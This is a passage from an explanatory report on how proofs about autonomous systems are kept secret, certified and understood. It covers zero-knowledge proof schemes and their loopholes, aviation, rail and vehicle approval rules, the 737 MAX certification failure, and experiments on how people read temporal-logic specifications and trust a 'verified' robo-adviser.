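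The proof is the same tiny size for every system, but the manufacturer's work grows with the square of the number of states. The symbolic scheme avoids listing states. It describes the system with linear inequalities over whole numbers, so each requirement becomes a claim that certain inequalities have no common solution. For example, x ≤ 3 and x ≥ 5 cannot both hold, because adding x ≤ 3 to −x ≤ −5 gives 0 ≤ −2. By Farkas' lemma, if linear inequalities have no common solution, even in fractions, some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction like this one. The manufacturer commits to the secret inequalities and the weights, and proves that the weighted sum is a contradiction.

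Berrang and colleagues tested both schemes on the handshake, on DHCP (the protocol a device uses to request a network address) and on a scheduler that lets several processes take turns. They used a cloud machine with 32 processors and 64 gigabytes of memory, and set a two-hour limit.

| Test system | States | Explicit-state: prepare and prove | Explicit-state: check | Symbolic: prepare and prove | Symbolic: check |
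|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handshake with short waits | 390 | 19 s | 0.2 s | 1 min | 10 s |
| Handshake as described above | 6,200 | out of memory | – | 1 min | 10 s |
| DHCP, small version | 3,600 | 35 min | 38 s | 26 min | 3 min |
| DHCP, largest version | 2 million | over 2 h | – | 26 min | 3 min |
| Scheduler, five processes | 1,200 | 34 min | 3 s | out of memory | – |

The symbolic scheme takes as long for 3,600 states as for 2 million, because its running time depends on the number of requirements. The small and large DHCP models both have 2,847 requirements, while the scheduler has 38,427. So neither scheme is better for every system.

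These systems have a similar number of states to the aircraft agents that researchers model checked in the 2010s. The approach cannot yet handle vehicle dynamics. The braking theorem contains the nonlinear term v², and Berrang and colleagues leave systems with continuous motion to future work.

The cryptography reveals nothing about the committed transitions, but the public parts can reveal something about them. For example, the ranking function for the handshake shows that the program makes at most three attempts. Berrang and colleagues acknowledge that a certificate could, in the extreme case, determine the whole system, and that nobody yet has a systematic way to choose certificates that reveal less.

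### When a valid proof is empty

The earlier certificate about two switches, x and y, derived a contradiction from four rules. ZKUNSAT, which Luo and colleagues introduced in 2022, checks such certificates in zero knowledge. The prover commits to every line and proves that each new line follows from two earlier ones, without revealing which two. The verifier learns the number of lines and the length of the longest one.

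Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, identified a dilemma in using ZKUNSAT to verify products. The tool hides the proof but not the formula. If the formula is public, a buyer can usually just run a solver on it. If the formula is secret, a dishonest manufacturer can add two lines to it, "z is on" and "z is off". The formula is then unsatisfiable whatever the product does, so the proof is valid but provides no information about the product.

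Their remedy is to keep only part of the formula secret. Suppose the rule is that a car's brake signal must be on whenever its obstacle signal is on. The public part describes a violation: obstacle on, brake off. The secret part describes the circuit. The verifier then checks four things:

1. The public part describes the right violation. The manufacturer opens these commitments, so the verifier can read them.
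2. The two parts together are unsatisfiable.
3. The secret part is satisfiable on its own, so it contains no contradiction like the one about z.
4. The two parts share only the circuit's inputs and outputs, so any contradiction between them must concern those.

These checks defeat the trick with z, but as stated they seem to allow a subtler one. Suppose the secret part is the single line "the obstacle signal is off". This line is satisfiable, uses only a shared signal, and contradicts the public part. It passes all four checks even though it describes no circuit. In effect, the manufacturer has hidden an environment assumption in the secret part. To exclude this, the verifier would also need a proof that the secret part permits every possible input. Shen and colleagues consider a sale in which the buyer eventually receives the design and could then notice the trick, but a regulator or passenger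 who never sees the design would have no such opportunity.

Zero-knowledge model checking has the same difficulty. A manufacturer could commit to a system with no transitions. Its polynomial would be 0 everywhere, including at every forbidden transition, so the verifier would accept the proof. The proved statement would be true, since a system that never does anything never waits forever, but it would give no information about the product.

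Shen and colleagues used their method to prove that secret circuits compute the same functions as public reference designs. A smaller circuit for a well-known function is valuable, so its designer might want to prove that it is correct without revealing it. They tested 37 circuits. The proof for a four-bit adder took 3.3 seconds. The proof for one step of the AES encryption standard, which replaces each byte with another, took 83 minutes, or 29 with a shortcut that reveals more about the proof's structure. The time rises steeply with size. Proofs for circuits that multiply two four-bit, five-bit and six-bit numbers took 53 seconds, 7 minutes and 69 minutes, and processors routinely multiply 64-bit numbers.

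Their protocol and ZKUNSAT also convince only the verifier who takes part, because that verifier holds a secret key. Anyone else would have to consider that the two sides might have colluded. A manufacturer would need to repeat the protocol for each buyer, or all buyers would have to trust one verifier. With zero-knowledge model checking, the manufacturer can publish the proofs once for everyone.

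### Proofs that run out of memory

Even when the formula is public, a company may want to hide the proof, for instance because it reveals how a commercial solver works. Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, tried to make ZKUNSAT practical for larger formulas. With a 32-gigabyte memory limit, the original tool succeeded on 220 of 510 proofs for problems from a 2002 solver competition and ran out of memory on the rest.

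The cause was the format of the proofs. Modern solvers record a chain of many steps as one line, but ZKUNSAT needs a separate line, with its own commitment, for every step. Checking a whole chain at once saves memory but shows the verifier the chain's length, which reveals something about the proof. Karthikeyan and colleagues therefore gave all chains the same length by splitting long ones and padding short ones with steps that change nothing. With chains of 16 steps, the tool certified 357 of the 510 proofs. Chains of 32 steps saved more memory but took longer, and the tool certified only 339. The prover must choose the length before looking at the proof, because a choice based on the proof could leak information about it.

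This is 62 per cent more than before, but the problems are more than 20 years old. Karthikeyan and colleagues expect fewer successes on recent problems, whose proofs tend to be much larger.

### Linking the proof to the running program

A commitment also does not show which program a car is running. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) calls this the deployment integrity gap. Their framework helps companies produce zero-knowledge proofs for auditors, for example that a bank's approved model computed a given credit score. A dishonest company could keep proving facts about the approved model while using a different one for its customers. They cite Volkswagen, whose engine software behaved differently during emissions tests, as a precedent. In their view, zero-knowledge auditing still requires trust. The auditor no longer has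 to trust the company's honesty about the statement proved, but must trust the cryptography and the link between the commitment and the real model.

Proofs of this kind also establish less than formal verification does. They show that a known model produced a particular output from a particular input, but not how it behaves on other inputs. They are slow, too. In tests by Scaramuzza and colleagues, proving one run of a small image-recognition network took about 7.8 seconds. Such proofs could help investigators after an accident, but a car could not wait for one before braking.

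Hardware attestation can help close the gap. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that shields a program from the rest of the machine. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program, a short number that in practice identifies it uniquely, and signs it with a key built into the chip, so a remote verifier can confirm which program is running. But if the program is secret, the fingerprint doesn't reveal what it does, and the verifier has to rely on the developer for that information.

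Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes linking the fingerprint to facts about the source code through a chain of certificates:

1. A build program in a protected area compiles the secret source code. It certifies that source code with fingerprint A produced a program with fingerprint B.
2. An audit program in a protected area examines the same source code. It certifies that source code with fingerprint A received a certain verdict under published settings.
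3. The car's hardware reports that it is running a program with fingerprint B.
4. The verifier checks that the fingerprints match, and concludes that the running program comes from source code that received this verdict.

The first step uses attestable builds, which Hugenroth and colleagues introduced in 2025. The audit can be any automatic check, including a proof checker. A manufacturer could feed its secret program and secret proof into the checker, publish the specification and assumptions as part of the settings, and let everyone see the verdict. Existing tools need little change to run in a protected area and slow down modestly there, so this could work for proofs far too large for zero-knowledge methods.

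In exchange, the verifier has to trust more parties. The chip maker must have built the hardware correctly and kept its signing keys safe. The build and audit programs must be free of serious faults, which outsiders can look for because the programs have to be public. The machines' host must also be trustworthy, since an attack called TEE.fail can extract the signing keys with equipment that costs less than 1,000 dollars. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, host the building and auditing. That does not protect the computer inside the car, which the manufacturer, mechanics and owner can all reach. An attacker who extracted that computer's key could make the computer report fingerprint B while running different software.

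The developer can also run many audits and show only the favourable ones. Imamura proposes that relying parties specify which audits they require. The certificates do not cover external software that the program loads later, such as a shared library. An update that changes the program requires new certificates.

### Which of the five questions get an answer

| Question | Zero-knowledge model checking | Attestable audit with a proof checker |
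|---|---|---|
| What did the developer prove? | Yes: the property is public | Yes: the settings include it |
| Of which model, under which assumptions? | Mostly hidden with the system | Published assumptions are visible, but others may be hidden in the model |
| Is the proof valid? | Yes, if the cryptography and setup are sound | Yes, if the hardware and checker are sound |
| Is the proved system the one running? | No | Largely, if the proof is about the source code itself and the car's hardware is secure |
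| Does the property cover the harm feared? | Readers can judge the public property | Readers can judge the public property |

Secrecy most hinders checking the model and its assumptions, because outsiders can no longer read the model to find what its developers assumed. Buyers could demand that developers publish the whole model of the environment, including how obstacles move and how often a brake link fails, and keep only the controller secret. The partly secret formula is an example of how to make this split, but someone must also prove that the secret part does not restrict its inputs.

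Secrecy also prevents auditors from inspecting a system's code. Auditors of the verified distributed systems found bugs in code that the proofs didn't cover, and no zero-knowledge proof would have revealed them.

None of these papers reports use on a deployed autonomous system. The researchers tested their tools on network protocols, small circuits, competition problems and small machine-learning models. Imamura's prototype certifies only that a security scanner examined a Python script, and does not yet implement every step from source code to running program. Zero-knowledge proofs are used routinely elsewhere, for instance to hide payment details in the cryptocurrency Zcash.

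## What regulators and certifiers do with proofs

Most people who depend on an autonomous system never see the evidence that it is safe. A specialist reads it for them, as an aviation authority does for airline passengers. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a roadmap by Michael Fisher and colleagues, defines certification as an independent body's decision on whether a system complies with regulations, and calls this a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. A theorem about a model of the system gives the certifier only part of the grounds for deciding whether people may use the system.

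### From a theorem to an assurance case

An assurance case, which regulators often call a safety case, is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The argument divides a claim about the whole system into narrower claims until a test, a proof or a document can support each one. Engineers often diagram the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, which has boxes for claims, reasoning, context and evidence.

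In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025), Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues verified a design for a robot that patrols a nuclear store and measures radiation. One component, the safety wrapper, sits between the programs that plan the route and drive the motors. It orders full speed after a green reading, reduced speed after an amber one and a stop after a red one. The fragment below uses two of their proofs. The sensor test in the last row is invented.

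| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot stops when radiation is critical |
| Argument | The wrapper controls the robot's speed, so it is enough that the wrapper orders a stop and the motors obey |
| Proof | After a red reading, the wrapper's model can do nothing except order speed 0 |
| Proof | The model never gets stuck in any of its 209 states |
| Assumption | The sensor reports red whenever radiation is critical |
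| Test evidence for the assumption | Engineers expose the sensor to critical radiation 300 times, and it reports red every time |

The case needs both proofs. For the first, the model checker compared everything the wrapper can do with a list of permitted actions. A wrapper that froze after a red reading would pass this check because it would do nothing forbidden, so the second proof shows that the wrapper cannot freeze. Neither proof includes a time limit, and Abeywickrama and colleagues list a separate requirement that the speed change immediately.

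The sensor test is weaker than the proofs. After 300 successes in a row, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that the sensor misses fewer than 1 in 100 critical readings. If the robot encounters critical radiation 50 times a year, it could still fail to stop once every two years. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 successes in a row. A certifier who wants a safer robot should therefore ask for more sensor tests, or a second sensor, before asking for more proofs. The full case would also need evidence that the motors respond to commands and that the program matches the model.

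Assurance cases go out of date whenever engineers change the software, and updating them by hand is slow and prone to copying errors. Abeywickrama and colleagues wrote a plugin that automates part of the work. Each time an engineer saves the file of properties, the plugin reruns the probabilistic model checker PRISM and rewrites the argument, with one claim per property, linked to its formula and result. Engineers still have to manually connect the other model checker's results, including the two proofs in the table, and add notes on which assumptions the robot should monitor. The monitors are left for future work.

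Automation keeps the argument consistent with the formulas, but someone still has to read the formulas. One property in the PRISM model is meant to guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers Caution mode. The formula is

P ≥ 1 [F (rad = 1 ∧ sw = 1)]

where rad = 1 means warning-level radiation and sw = 1 means Caution mode. It requires only that, with probability 1, the two occur together at some point in the mission. A robot that ignored nine warnings and obeyed the tenth would satisfy the formula. A perfect robot that might finish its mission without meeting any radiation would violate it. The plugin would put this formula into the argument as readily as a correct one, so the certifier would have to notice the difference.

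### Aviation and rail give credit for proofs

Developers get certification credit for a proof if the certifier accepts it in place of something else the rules require, such as tests. Civil aviation has the clearest rules for this. Authorities accept the standard DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is fit for use. Under DO-178C, software must meet up to 71 objectives, depending on how dangerous a failure would be. DO-333, a supplement from 2011, lets developers meet some of these objectives with formal methods.

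DO-333 gives credit for a proof only if the developer shows that the method never reports a false property as true, and states and justifies every assumption. If a proof about source code replaces tests of the compiled program, the developer must also show that the compiler preserved the property. The developer must still run some tests on the real hardware. These conditions address several weaknesses that audits found in verified software. Airbus replaced some tests of individual program units with proofs for the A380 before DO-333 existed.

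The standards were written for conventional software, and according to Fisher and colleagues they give relatively little guidance on autonomous operation. They also fit learned components poorly, because nobody writes a detailed requirement for each of a network's parameters. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the conditions in which the network will work, show that the training data cover them, and provide evidence that the network handles new data and small disturbances. Formal methods can provide some of this evidence. The guidance covers systems that assist or work with a person, but not yet systems that act without supervision. EASA began consulting on more formal rules in November 2025.

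The 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 explains how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness. Developers who follow it still choose which inputs to certify and how much those inputs may change, so compliance alone does not make a certificate useful on the road.

Railways also have long experience with proofs. In 1998, Paris opened a driverless metro line whose safety software was developed with a proof method called B. European authorities rely on assessment bodies to check rail equipment against standards. Fisher and colleagues describe this process as strongly schematic, with formal methods among the best practices required for safety-critical software. Because of the cost, developers use formal verification only for the most critical functions, mainly signalling and braking.

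Trains suit this approach because rails restrict where they can go and barriers keep people off many driverless lines. Fisher and colleagues report that a driverless underground system in Nuremberg ran for over a decade without an accident. At present, trackside equipment or a control centre gives a train permission to enter each section of track. A train that decided for itself whether the track ahead was free would be harder to approve, and the roadmap found no clear way to do so. The status of home-care robots is even less certain, since regulators may treat them as industrial robots, medical devices or ordinary electrical goods.

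### Road vehicles need a safety case and tests

Carmakers can include proofs in their evidence, but approval mainly depends on safety cases, management audits and tests. In June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle standards approved two texts on automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must show this through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system and report on how their vehicles perform after sale.

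In a meeting report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Manufacturers can therefore use formal proofs, and assessors decide how much weight to give each proof. A guidance document on suitable evidence was still a draft in mid-2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

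Engineers use safety cases partly because driving records take too long to collect. In *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024) consider a requirement of less than one accident per million hours on major highways in daylight. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, an operator would need about three million hours without an accident, or almost 700 cars driving 12 hours a day for a year. Leahy and colleagues note that the public would meanwhile share the road with unverified vehicles. Engineers instead derive requirements for the sensors, brakes and software, and argue that these together make the car safe enough.

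The two UN texts have different legal effects. Countries that belong to the agreement behind the Global Technical Regulation are expected to start their own process for adopting it, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The UN sent it to them on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). It takes effect after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so it was not yet in force in early December.

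Governments have already found gaps in it. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists requirements with no matching assessment instructions, and instructions that match no requirement. Japan has raised the problem of cars in which a single AI model does everything from perception to steering. Such a car has no separate decision-making program of the kind researchers model checked in aircraft, and the cause of an accident is harder to find.

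The EU has had its own approval scheme for driverless vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* requires the manufacturer to submit a description of the system, its safety concept, its acceptance criteria and the methods used to verify it. The manufacturer must also include a statement that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. An approval authority, or a testing organisation working for it, then assesses the documents.

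A manufacturer can influence even a physical test. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a change made in March 2026, sets tests for cars that park themselves. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" in the car's path, for example behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A system that cannot detect a crawling toddler might therefore be tested only with a larger dummy. The regulation also requires the car to avoid every collision with road users in its path. The authority sets the pass criteria and may order extra tests, so it can correct a choice that favors the manufacturer, but only if it notices the problem.

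The EU AI Act, in force since 2024, adds little to this directly. For cars, aircraft and trains, it mostly defers to the laws of each sector. The Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules under those laws. Developers of high-risk systems that the Act governs in full must document their testing and validation, but they need not supply formal proofs.

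### Who may read the evidence

| Regime | Status in early December 2026 | Role of proofs | Who sees the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft software (DO-178C, DO-333) | In use | Can replace some tests and reviews | Developer; authority or its delegates on inspection |
| European rail | In use | Expected for the most critical functions | Developer, assessment body and authority |
| EU approval of driverless vehicles | In force, amended in March 2026 | Optional evidence | Approval authority or its testing organisation |
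| UN Regulation No. 185 | Open to objections until the end of January 2027 | Optional evidence in the safety case | Approval authority and its assessors |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, but needs further regulations | Not yet settled | Government and the inspectors it appoints |
| US federal rules | No approval before sale; voluntary guidance under revision | Optional | Developer; NHTSA if it investigates |
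| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard, third edition 2023 | Optional evidence in the safety case | Developer and an independent assessor |

None of these regimes gives passengers or bystanders a general right to read the proof, and buyers usually see only what the seller agrees to share. Even the authority may see little unless it asks. DO-178C requires a developer to submit only three documents, covering the plan, the list of what makes up the software and a summary of the results. The developer keeps the rest, which inspectors can examine.

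The British law requires the government to aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. *UN automated driving regulation*, a briefing by the law firm Shoosmiths, reports that the government still had to write the regulations and guidance needed to apply the law. These will determine what evidence a manufacturer has to hand over.

IEEE 7001, the transparency standard described earlier, scores a system from 0 to 5 separately for each audience, so a system could score highly for certifiers and poorly for passengers. Even a good score for passengers would not mean that they can see a proof's assumptions. For example, they could learn why a car braked without learning what braking strength its safety proof assumed.

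Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes more than these rules require. It releases crash data and compares its crash rates with those of human drivers. A 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, covered 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver. *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, which Waymo published in 2023, explains how the company structures its safety case and what kinds of evidence go into it, but does not include the evidence.

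The crash data are probably more useful to a passenger than a proof would be, because they come from real roads and include injuries from any cause. But the company may since have replaced the software they describe, and the cities and weather may differ from the passenger's own. An insurer could use the data to estimate premiums, but not to tell which assumptions would fail if the service moved to a snowy city.

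### Why people delegate, and how it goes wrong

The strongest practical reason for delegation is that a few people who can read formulas such as the one about Caution mode can protect millions who can't read them. Authorities can also demand trade secrets that a manufacturer would never publish, and so can be more certain of what the car is running than today's confidential proofs allow. They can punish deception by refusing approval or ordering a recall, and the British Act makes it a crime for companies to give false safety information or withhold it.

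These advantages depend on what the assessor learns and who pays for the work. Manufacturers often pay private testing organisations to assess their vehicles, so an organisation known for strictness may lose customers to a more lenient one. The manufacturer also chooses much of what the assessor reads. A British government paper on approving driving systems separately from the cars that use them (summarised by GlobalAutoRegs) warns that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear.

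Industry also helps interpret the rules. In October 2026 a new UN workshop began discussing how to apply Regulation No. 185. Canada, France and Japan chair it, but its secretaries come from the TÜV Association, which represents testing companies, and OICA, which represents carmakers. Both associations have knowledge that governments need, and their members have money at stake in how demanding the assessments become.

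The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when a certifier depends on the developer, although formal proofs were not at issue. Two of these airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused an automatic system called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf.

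In 2020, a committee of the US House of Representatives reported that Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would react to an MCAS fault within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not share this with the FAA. The committee also found several cases in which the authorised employees had failed to represent the FAA's interests. In a 2016 survey, 39 per cent of respondents had perceived potential undue pressure.

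In assurance-case terms, Boeing had test evidence against its four-second assumption, and the FAA did not see it. Better mathematics would not have helped, because an FAA engineer would have needed to know that the assumption mattered and to ask for every test of it, including the unfavourable ones. After the crashes, Congress passed a law in 2020 that gave the FAA more control over the company employees who act on its behalf. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than 2.5 billion dollars to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA.

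Publishing the assumptions would let more people look for such problems. An airline's pilots could have questioned an assumed reaction time of four seconds if it had been published, and a taxi operator could question a published value for braking on wet roads. Neither figure reveals much about how a product works, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to hide it. *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems through Verifiability* (Mousavi, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) makes a wider proposal for a "verified autonomy store" that would supply each component with its models, properties and verification evidence, and check it again after every update. Buyers could then hire their own experts to check the evidence. The store is a long-term research goal, and companies with secret designs would have little reason to join unless large buyers insisted.

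### What regulators would have to write down

Fisher and colleagues argue that regulators cannot simply apply existing rules to autonomous systems, because the rules assume a human operator with common sense. Nobody tells pilots to avoid crashing on purpose or to give passengers time to fasten their seat belts. Software lacks this background knowledge, so someone has to turn it into explicit requirements.

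Their roadmap divides a system into three layers and suggests checking each in a different way:

- The reactions layer handles quick responses, as an autopilot does. Engineers can analyse or test it much as they do today.
- The rules layer follows regulations such as the Rules of the Air. Model checking can show that it obeys those that someone has formalised.
- The principles layer decides what to do when the rules do not fit the situation, for example whether to cross into another lane to pass an obstacle. Regulators would have to state which rules may give way, and to what.

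The last of these is the hardest to certify. An unmanned aircraft that is about to crash should cross a virtual boundary over empty land if staying inside it would mean crashing into a town. A proof could show that the software ranks these outcomes correctly, but only after a regulator has ranked them. In less obvious cases, governments, manufacturers and the public may disagree about the ranking.

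Fisher and colleagues suggest looking for the missing requirements in how authorities license people. They would list the abilities a person must show to get a pilot's or driver's licence, add those that examiners take for granted, and decide how to test each one in software. The tests would often have to change. For example, a written exam works for people because they cannot memorise every answer, but a program can store the whole rulebook without being able to apply it.

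Regulators also need to specify how much the system must do. An air traffic control program that grounded all aircraft would prevent every collision, and a proof of that would be valid. Fisher and colleagues therefore want regulators to set a minimum level of service, such as a limit on how long a flight may wait for permission to take off. Their roadmap leaves open how regulators should establish that the verification tools themselves are correct, though the independently checkable proofs of 2026 partly address this.

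Even a thorough regulator may leave the public unconvinced. *Formal Verification for Human-Centred Trust in AI* (Salehi Fathabadi, 2026) uses the term "certification theatre" for systems that meet formal requirements but fail to address people's concerns about understanding, control and accountability. It is a position paper and reports no experiment on how people react to certificates. The term also groups certificates that people do not understand with certificates that leave out the harm they fear. Airline passengers do not understand DO-178C, but it can still protect them. The criticism is much stronger in the second case, because people are then less protected than they suppose.

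Salehi Fathabadi proposes that passengers, pedestrians and others help write the specifications and challenge the assumptions. Writing the specifications would be difficult. One example formula requires every routing decision to come with an explanation e for which "comprehensible(e)" is true, but no one has defined this condition in a way a program could check. People without training could more easily help decide which harms to consider and which assumptions to accept. For example, a cyclists' group could object, without knowing temporal logic, that a proof covers only stationary objects, as long as someone publishes the property in plain words before the authority approves the car.

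## Experiments on what people understand and trust

A cyclists' group can object to a proof only if its members understand what the proof covers. Three studies published between 2023 and 2025 tested parts of this understanding. One tested whether people can read a specification, and the other two tested whether calling a product verified changes how people feel about it and what they would do with it.

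### Can people read a specification?

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to judge rules for a team of simulated robots playing capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach the flag and bring it home while avoiding red robots, which never moved. The rules were formulas in signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic with time limits and numerical thresholds. For each case, participants saw the starting positions and a rule, and chose one of three answers:

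- The rule is valid, because every plan that obeys it wins.
- The rule is invalid, because no plan can obey it.
- The rule is invalid, because a plan can obey it and still lose.

A person who reviews a specification has to make the same kind of judgement, namely whether everything the specification permits is acceptable.

Participants read instructions and answered practice questions with feedback, then judged 30 cases picked at random from a set of 60. They earned 5 dollars plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best performers earned another 25 dollars. On average they got 13.6 answers right, or 45 per cent. Random guessing would have scored about 33 per cent, and answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent, because that was the correct answer in half of the 60 cases.

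Participants usually recognised a valid rule. When a rule allowed the blue team to lose, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped there. Take the rule

F flag ∧ F home

which means that the robot is at the flag at some time and at home at some time. It is easy to picture a robot that fetches the flag and returns, which obeys the rule and wins. But a robot that starts at home has already satisfied the second half, so it can go to the flag and stay there forever. The correct rule is F(flag ∧ F home), which makes the robot come home after it has reached the flag. In safety work, accepting a bad rule is usually worse than rejecting a good one, because it leaves the danger in place.

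The researchers showed participants rules written as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but neither English nor trees made them significantly more accurate. Longer and more deeply nested rules were not significantly harder, but the longest had only 49 symbols. Publishing a specification in plain words may not be enough, because people can understand each word of a rule and still fail to notice what it permits.

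Thirteen participants rated themselves as familiar with formal methods. Familiarity was associated with higher scores, but these 13 had widely varying scores and were just as confident when wrong as when right. A fleet operator who hires such a specialist therefore can't treat the specialist's confidence as a sign of accuracy. However, the group was small, and its members were not necessarily practised at this task. The researchers also had to lower some people's ratings of their own knowledge because a few had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic.

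Specialists would normally use tools for such work. A model checker can decide whether every permitted plan wins, if someone has written "wins" as a formula. People would then read only that formula, instead of working out the consequences of each rule. The experiment is strong evidence against asking people to validate rules by eye, but weaker evidence about specialists with good software.

#### Mistakes that trained people make

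Earlier experiments had tested only people with some training, and they made systematic mistakes too. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic, the version with G and F but no clock times. According to Siu and colleagues' summary, participants often misunderstood "eventually" and "until", and sometimes ignored or added an "always" or "eventually". They did well when translating formulas into English but made many mistakes when translating English into formulas. Developers mostly translate English into formulas, because a requirement usually starts as an English sentence.

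"Until" is easy to get wrong. In ordinary speech, "the alarm sounds until someone presses the button" suggests that the alarm then stops. In temporal logic, someone must eventually press the button, but the alarm may keep sounding after that. A developer who assumes the formula requires the alarm to stop could prove it for an alarm that never does.

Siu and colleagues reanalysed the part of this earlier data in which people judged whether a single run obeyed a formula. Accuracy was higher than in their own experiment, though people had only two answers to choose from. Participants again had more trouble with runs that broke the formula than with runs that obeyed it.

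Siu and colleagues also describe work by Vinter on Z, a language for writing specifications, which found that trained computer scientists fell back on everyday habits of reasoning when a formula mentioned familiar real-world things. A formula about pedestrians and brakes might therefore be easier to misjudge than the same formula about p and q, because readers fill in the meaning they expect. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

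Many researchers have described temporal logic as easy for people to interpret. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that made such claims. Three cited relevant research from the social sciences, and none had tested the claim on anyone except its authors. One formula they quote from this literature includes the condition that z stays below 1.69 from time 470 to time 491.

### A verified financial adviser

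Most passengers will never see a formula, but at most a label or a sentence on a website. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such a statement in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*. A robo-adviser is a program that invests a customer's money. In an online experiment, 520 people imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much of it to hand to an adviser at an online bank.

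The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four advisers. Three were versions of an AI called FinBot. The first came with no information about its quality. The second had a certificate from TÜV, a German testing organisation well known for inspecting cars. They described the third as mathematically verified, with its correct functioning formally proven. The fourth adviser was a human with a professional certificate. They added a warning to the certified FinBot's description that the certificate did not ensure correct results, and one to the verified FinBot's description that the proof did not ensure proper working processes.

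| Adviser | People | Trust (1 to 5) | Sense of understanding (1 to 5) | Mean investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information | 129 | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 130 | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, verified | 133 | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 128 | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Trust, mistrust and ratings of dependability did not differ significantly among the three versions of FinBot. The median investment was €15,000 higher for the verified version, but investments did not differ significantly in either of two statistical tests (p = 0.54 and 0.42). Tausch and colleagues ask in their subtitle whether verification is "decisive for investment behavior", and these results do not support that description.

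The means are a better guide than the medians here because people tended to choose round sums such as €50,000 and €80,000. If few answers lie between two popular sums, a handful of people who choose differently can move the median by thousands of euros. On average, the verified FinBot received about €4,300 more than the one without information. Because the answers varied widely, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about €3,000 less to €12,000 more. The experiment therefore neither demonstrates a useful effect nor rules one out.

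The verified label made people feel that they understood the adviser better, as measured with statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works." Tausch and colleagues regard this as a benefit. But the label gives little information about how FinBot chooses investments, and the researchers did not test whether people's ideas about it were correct. If the label makes people feel they understand more than they do, it could discourage them from asking about the assumptions behind the verification.

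#### What a gain or a loss does to trust

At the end, half the participants read that the adviser had gained 10 per cent a year over five imaginary years, which would have turned an investment of €50,000 into about €80,500. The other half read that it had lost 3 per cent a year, which would have reduced the same investment to about €42,900. The text attributed the result partly to the market.

This information had a large effect. Trust rose after gains and fell after losses, and people rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. The researchers had expected a loss to damage trust in a verified adviser more than in an unverified one, because people would expect more of a verified adviser, but they found no clear sign that it did.

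The result was poor evidence of the adviser's quality. The proof concerned whether FinBot respected a customer's attitude to risk, and an adviser can do that perfectly and still lose money in a falling market. Passengers may make the same mistake with cars. A hundred safe trips will probably reassure them more than a proof will, even though a hundred trips provide almost no evidence about rare faults, as the earlier comparison of two car makes showed.

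The money in this experiment was imaginary, which may have made the adviser's quality seem unimportant. The explanation of verification was also short. Tausch and colleagues are planning a follow-up with incentives and a fuller explanation.

#### Seals and labels in earlier research

Tausch and colleagues also review earlier studies of labels. Some found that a seal on a shopping website increased trust, and others found no effect. One proposed explanation is that a seal helps only sellers whom people do not yet trust much. In a 2024 study by some of the same researchers, a seal promising a mathematical proof of an AI system did not increase trust, although people rated such a seal as more important than seals for transparency or training data.

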